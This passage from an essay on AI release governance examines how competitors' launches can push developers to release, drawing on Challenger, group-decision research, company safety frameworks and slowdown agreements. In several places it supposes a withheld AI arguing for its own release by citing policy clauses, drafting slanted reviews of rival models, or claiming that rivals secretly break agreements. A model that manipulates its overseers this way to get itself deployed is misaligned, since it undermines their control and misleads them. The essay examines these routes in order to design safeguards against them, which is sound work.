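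Before a flight, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the disaster that the engineers instead had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund testified that he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the booster would fail and could not. No shuttle had ever flown in such cold, so nobody could have proved it either way, and whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

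A rival's launch could reverse the burden of proof in an AI company in much the same way. A committee that should require evidence that the system is safe may instead ask doubters to show that it is less safe than the competitor's. Doubters who have only a few alarming test results and no access to the competitor's model would lose that debate even if they were right.

The people at the meeting also overlooked useful available data. The engineers concentrated on flights with damaged rings, one of which was on a warm day, so the link with temperature looked weak. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found that rings were damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all four launches at 63°F or below.

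In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol had followed their own rules and had gradually come to treat damage to the shuttle's O-rings as normal. She disputes the usual account, in which managers knowingly risked lives to meet a schedule. If she is right, a developer should worry more about its staff getting used to repeated minor incidents than about the pressure they feel in the week of a rival's launch.

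The decision differed from an AI release in several ways:

- Challenger already had a launch date, and the engineers wanted to stop it. A withheld AI stays withheld unless somebody acts, although a company may set a release date before it has the test results.
- The pressure came from a schedule and an important customer. NASA was considering a second supplier of boosters, but nobody argued that a rival would otherwise launch something more dangerous.
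- Waiting for a warmer day might have taken only a few days, whereas a developer may have to withhold a system for months or years.
- The engineers had a specific fault and data from earlier flights. AI developers may have no comparable record for a new kind of system.
- No AI took part in the discussion or supplied the analysis.

### When groups decide better

Groups can also be much better at reasoning than individuals. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. This kind of problem is easy for a group because a member who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the others. Part of the rival argument can be tested in the same way. If one person points out that criminals have no reason to leave a rival's model for a safer one, colleagues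 can follow the reasoning and lower their estimate of displacement. But they can't settle whether the system is safe this way, because nobody can demonstrate that in a meeting.

The finding that groups compete more also has an exception when losses are uncertain. Gong and colleagues had 202 people, mostly students, decide alone or in threes whether to pay to prevent losses that could affect both sides. Groups were 48 percentage points less likely than individuals to pay when the losses were certain, but 31 points more likely when the losses were only possible. The researchers suggest that group members wanted to avoid guilt and blame for harming others, and felt pressure to follow social norms.

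The harm from releasing an AI is also uncertain, so this second game resembles a release decision more closely than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma does. A committee might therefore be more careful than any of its members would be alone. But a player who paid in the game reduced her own risk more than her opponent's, and if both paid, neither faced any risk. A developer that withholds its system is still exposed to whatever its rivals release. If its committee thinks it can't reduce the danger, the members have less reason to feel guilty about adding to it.

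How a group thinks about its rival may matter too. *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences* reports that earlier research found groups competed less when they were led to consider the future. That study asked players to predict how their own choice would affect their opponent's next choice. A release committee could ask the same about a competitor, which would help it notice that its own launch might push the rival to move faster.

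Even one dissenter can make a large difference. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a unanimous group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, they made this mistake only about a quarter as often. Disagreement also helps groups pool scattered facts. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups whose members favoured different options at the start were more likely to find the best one, even if nobody had favoured it. OpenAI's own researchers raised concerns before the company decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so dissent can also affect real releases.

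A reviewer from outside the company is valuable mainly because a rival's launch doesn't affect her in the same way. In the earlier example, the chance that all five members agree to a mistaken release just after a launch is about 5%. Suppose an outsider who owns no shares and has no product to defend replaces one of them, and her own chance of agreeing stays at 5% after the launch. The chance that all five agree then falls to about 0.5%. If the company instead kept the original five and added a sixth insider with a 55% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six agree would be about 2.8%.

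These calculations assume that the company can't get around a veto. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it instead. The NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had objected.

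## Release policies that admit the argument or limit it

A written safety policy should make it easier to refuse a release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all adopted policies under which competitors' conduct can change the company's own requirements. A withheld AI at one of these companies could cite its developer's policy when arguing that competition is a reason to release it.

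### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. A section on marginal risk deals with the possibility that another developer has such a system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI wrote that in this case "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

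- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

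OpenAI reasoned that a careless release by another developer raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. It included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

An AI could not trigger the clause with a forecast alone, because the rival must already have acted. If Anthropic had adopted the same clause by April 2026, a correct prediction about GPT-5.5 could hardly have triggered it before OpenAI released the model. The AI would also need evidence about the rival's safeguards, which outsiders can only partly test.

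The other conditions are less demanding. The last one requires OpenAI to stay "more protective than the other developer", which can still be unsafe. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a system with safeguards at 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and meet that condition. If every developer had this clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. The condition on overall risk is the real protection, but it depends on estimating how much harm OpenAI's weaker safeguards would add to the harm already coming from the rival, and that is easy to get wrong.

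Under the framework, OpenAI also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It judges this risk from public evidence about other companies' models. The four conditions don't apply to this step, so an AI that drafted the review of those models could influence the decision about its own safeguards without anyone announcing an adjustment.

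The people who check such claims mostly work for OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

Fortune reported immediate objections to the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as better organised than the old one but criticises it for generally not stating how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. This matters for the clause because outsiders can't easily tell that a company has weakened its safety requirements if they never knew what those requirements were.

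It is unclear whether the clause will survive. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the announcement that contains the clause. In November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release. This describes how OpenAI contains and monitors its models, not when it may relax its requirements.

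### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan gave the main reason for the change when he said that unilateral restraint would help nobody while rivals kept advancing. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

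An AI could establish this condition much more easily than OpenAI's. The condition concerns how capable the rivals are, so the AI wouldn't have to show that any of them was careless. Published test scores and launch dates would probably be enough evidence. Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. If the few months that usually separate the leading American companies don't count as a significant lead, Anthropic will hardly ever have one, and the old pledge would hardly ever have applied.

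The company can still choose to wait, as it did with its next training run. But an employee who wants to refuse has less support from a policy that permits caution than from one that requires it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary hostile to Anthropic, criticises the company's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did the same. It calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one rival would always decline. It considers the November delay little better, because Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

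Kaplan's reasoning is also in some tension with Anthropic's account of its own influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint by one developer can change what its rivals do, and the rival argument rests on a false assumption that their conduct is fixed.

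Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. He also points out that a company trying to lead by example has to stay near the front, which encourages its competitors to hurry. Dario Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

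Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, has the broadest condition of the three. The company wrote that some protections are worth much less to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. This reasoning is clearest for security, because guarding one model's weights does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another developer. It is weaker for protections against a model's own misconduct, since a system that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whatever other developers have done.

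An AI would only have to show that other developers had not adopted similar protections, which will nearly always be true of at least one of them. The framework does not require Google DeepMind to make a public announcement or compare the risks before relying on this condition. But the wording "may depend" does not commit the company to anything, so its staff could accept the AI's facts and still keep the protections.

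### Criteria written in advance

People who write a release standard before a system exists don't know how much money the system will make or which competitor will have just launched something. The system also can't help draft the standard, though an earlier model might.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI defined its threshold for Critical hacking ability, in part, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI did not have to decide then whether such an ability was dangerous, because it had already done so before Astra existed.

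But the framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. It required OpenAI to halt development until the company had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but according to Constantin's report, the company was still rewriting the framework eleven days after its announcement about Astra. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance but had to work out the safeguards with a valuable model waiting. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

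Fixing criteria early risks missing something. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, and its Critical level covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion on the grounds that it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm, and left it to the rules for its products. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning entirely unconvincing. A gatekeeper who followed the 2025 criteria exactly could approve a model without learning how well it could persuade her.

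A company can also rewrite its criteria when they become inconvenient. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes this more visible by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. A developer could go further and apply a looser standard only to models whose training starts after the change. An AI that argued for relaxing the rules would then not benefit from the change itself. This would also delay some sensible corrections.

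### Checking claims about competitors

A developer can ask people who own none of its shares and don't work on its products to check claims about rivals. They would investigate without using the withheld AI, so that the AI can't choose which facts they see. They would then report what evidence there is that a competitor is about to release something, where that evidence came from, and how often similar forecasts have been right.

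In the earlier examples, release caused 2 fewer units of harm over a year than withholding when it was the better choice, and 3.2 more when it was the worse one. Delaying a good release by two weeks for a check would add about 0.08 units of harm. The check would therefore be worthwhile if it had at least a 1 in 40 chance of preventing a bad release, assuming the release could not be undone.

Finding out about a rival's unreleased models is harder. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that could help. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, so lower is better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open mathematical problems. If these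 are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

If every developer published perplexity scores, a gatekeeper told that a rival was close could check how close. But the scores aren't yet comparable, because OpenAI measured its models on its own private code and developers train on different data. Pachocki also acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the comparability problem, while researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

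Better information about rivals could also make a race worse, as it did in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Pachocki accepts that his figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. The danger is smaller if independent checkers see the figures and tell the gatekeeper only whether a particular claim is true.

### Asking first whether the system is safe

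One group can record the harm it expects from a system before anyone discusses competitors. A second group then considers whether rivals' conduct justifies a release despite that harm. A competitor's launch can still affect the final decision, but it can't change the harm estimate unnoticed, and anyone who reads the record can see how much the argument about rivals influenced the outcome.

OpenAI could do this fairly easily because it already has separate bodies for recommending and deciding. The Safety Advisory Group would assess only the risk from the model itself, and the leadership would then consider the baseline risk from other companies. Amodei's proposed law would go further. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that fell short of the required safety standards. Those standards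 would depend on the model's level of capability, regardless of what rivals had released.

But a firm separation could also block a release that would reduce harm. A system that does 2 units of harm might replace one that does 10, and a group that considers only the 2 could reject it. The second group therefore needs the power to approve exceptions. If it approves one after every competitor's launch, the separation will produce a good record of what went wrong but achieve little else.

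### Partial access and outside evaluators

A gatekeeper who can only approve or refuse a release may feel that a good argument for helping hospitals obliges her to approve it. If she can also offer restricted access, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, she can allow the access the argument supports and refuse the rest. Restricting access still sets a company back, even if it charges the selected users. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

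Anthropic is trying something similar with internal use. According to Mynavi News, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research intended to make the next generation more capable. Staff may use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe to run internally. This gives people time to study the model before the company uses it to help develop its successor. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Partial access can also lead to full access through small steps that each look harmless next to the last, so the company should set the conditions for each step at the start.

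Outside evaluators add people who lose little if a release is refused. Amodei's September essay called for *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to host some. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's rules cover dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication of findings.

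These evaluators can contradict a slanted internal analysis, but if they can only publish their findings, they may be too late to stop a release. Amodei wants governments, or bodies they authorise, to test and audit frontier models, and he wants the authorities to be able to block a general release or even internal use when the risk is unacceptable. That would give outsiders a veto, which a company could not avoid by finding a more agreeable manager to sign off.

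Evaluation causes delay and gives each evaluator secrets that a competitor or a foreign government would like to have. Evaluators who want to be invited back may also soften their conclusions. Few people have the skills to do the work, so many evaluators will have worked for one of the companies or hope to.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse that Tan sees among AI developers. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for the rest, even if all of them mean well.

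Suppose five developers each hold a system whose release would do 1 unit of net harm. Each estimates the effect with an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release would do good. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. On average, the highest of the five estimates is slightly above zero, so the group tends to act as though a harmful release were mildly beneficial.

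This makes the rival argument's prediction more likely to be true. A developer that says "somebody will release it" would usually be right, even though every developer is well-meaning and most think release is a mistake. But when someone does release, the others learn more about how much developers' opinions vary than about whether release is wise.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which each member of a group should be less willing to act alone than its own judgement would suggest. The members can share their evidence and reasoning, or defer to a vote or an authority. If the five developers averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1%. Developers that can't talk to each other can still ask why none of the others has acted, and demand stronger evidence before acting themselves. If each waited for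 an estimate above about 0.8 instead of zero, the chance that any of them released would fall to 16%, the same as for one developer deciding alone.

The remedy restrains only the developers who adopt it. If three of the five hold back and the other two carry on as before, the chance of a mistaken release is still 29%, and those two are likely to be the least cautious. A careful developer may then return to the rival argument and conclude that its own restraint has left the decision to worse people. But restraint has halved the risk in this example. The developer would still need evidence that its release would displace the harm done by the others before it could justify joining in.

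The principle can also delay a benefit that only the most optimistic developer has noticed. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that if any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. A company that gives many people a veto will therefore withhold some systems that would have done good. Their remedy requires members to take account of what others know, which is difficult for companies that guard their research from each other, but it doesn't require giving everyone a veto.

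### Agreements to slow down together

All of these procedures leave the rival free to release. An agreement among developers could weaken the argument's premise by making the rival less likely to release. In the first numerical example of the rival argument, withholding did 8 units of expected harm because the rival had an 80% chance of releasing. If an agreement cut that chance to 10%, withholding would do only 1 unit of expected harm, and a system that did 4 units by itself would have no case for release.

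The idea of a joint slowdown gained support during 2026. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Besides calling for embedded evaluators, he proposed that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

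By early December, only the less demanding parts had been put into practice. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as self-regulation with four layers of oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it in court. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. Neither arrangement requires a company to withhold a system because another has withheld one.

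The stronger measures are still proposals. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. For example, they might have to wait for a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Altman supports the idea, but PYMNTS reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, and The Vanguard USA found no sign in his post that any other developer had agreed.

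In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. He also wanted the law to require risk assessments before training and internal use as well as before release. Congress has not passed such a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but might advance when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

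A law avoids an antitrust risk that a private agreement carries, since competitors who agree to keep products off the market may break antitrust rules. A law could also provide for inspections. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date for its training run or will see the day it starts, so only the company can confirm that the delay took place. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had disclosed a similar delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

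Without inspections, an agreement could simply change the form of the rival argument. A withheld AI that once predicted a competitor's launch could instead claim that the competitor was secretly breaking the agreement. That claim would be harder to check, and developers already inclined to distrust each other might easily believe it.

### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would leave out the Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is nine months and China's pace doesn't change. If the Americans stopped completely, China would catch up in nine months. If they went at half speed, China would catch up in 18 months, and the Americans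 would make nine months' progress in that time. Either way, the Americans would gain nine extra months for safety work before losing the lead.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is nowhere near enough. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

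Amodei still rejects a pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A national ban would stop American companies from acting on the rival argument, but not a foreign rival from releasing its AI.

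The nine-month calculation may be too pessimistic about an agreement that excludes China. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese developers learn from American models, a joint American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. The agreement would also bind an American developer's closest competitors, leaving only those that are months behind. An AI could still cite a Chinese laboratory to argue for its release, but it would have to explain why the developer should release it now instead of using those months.
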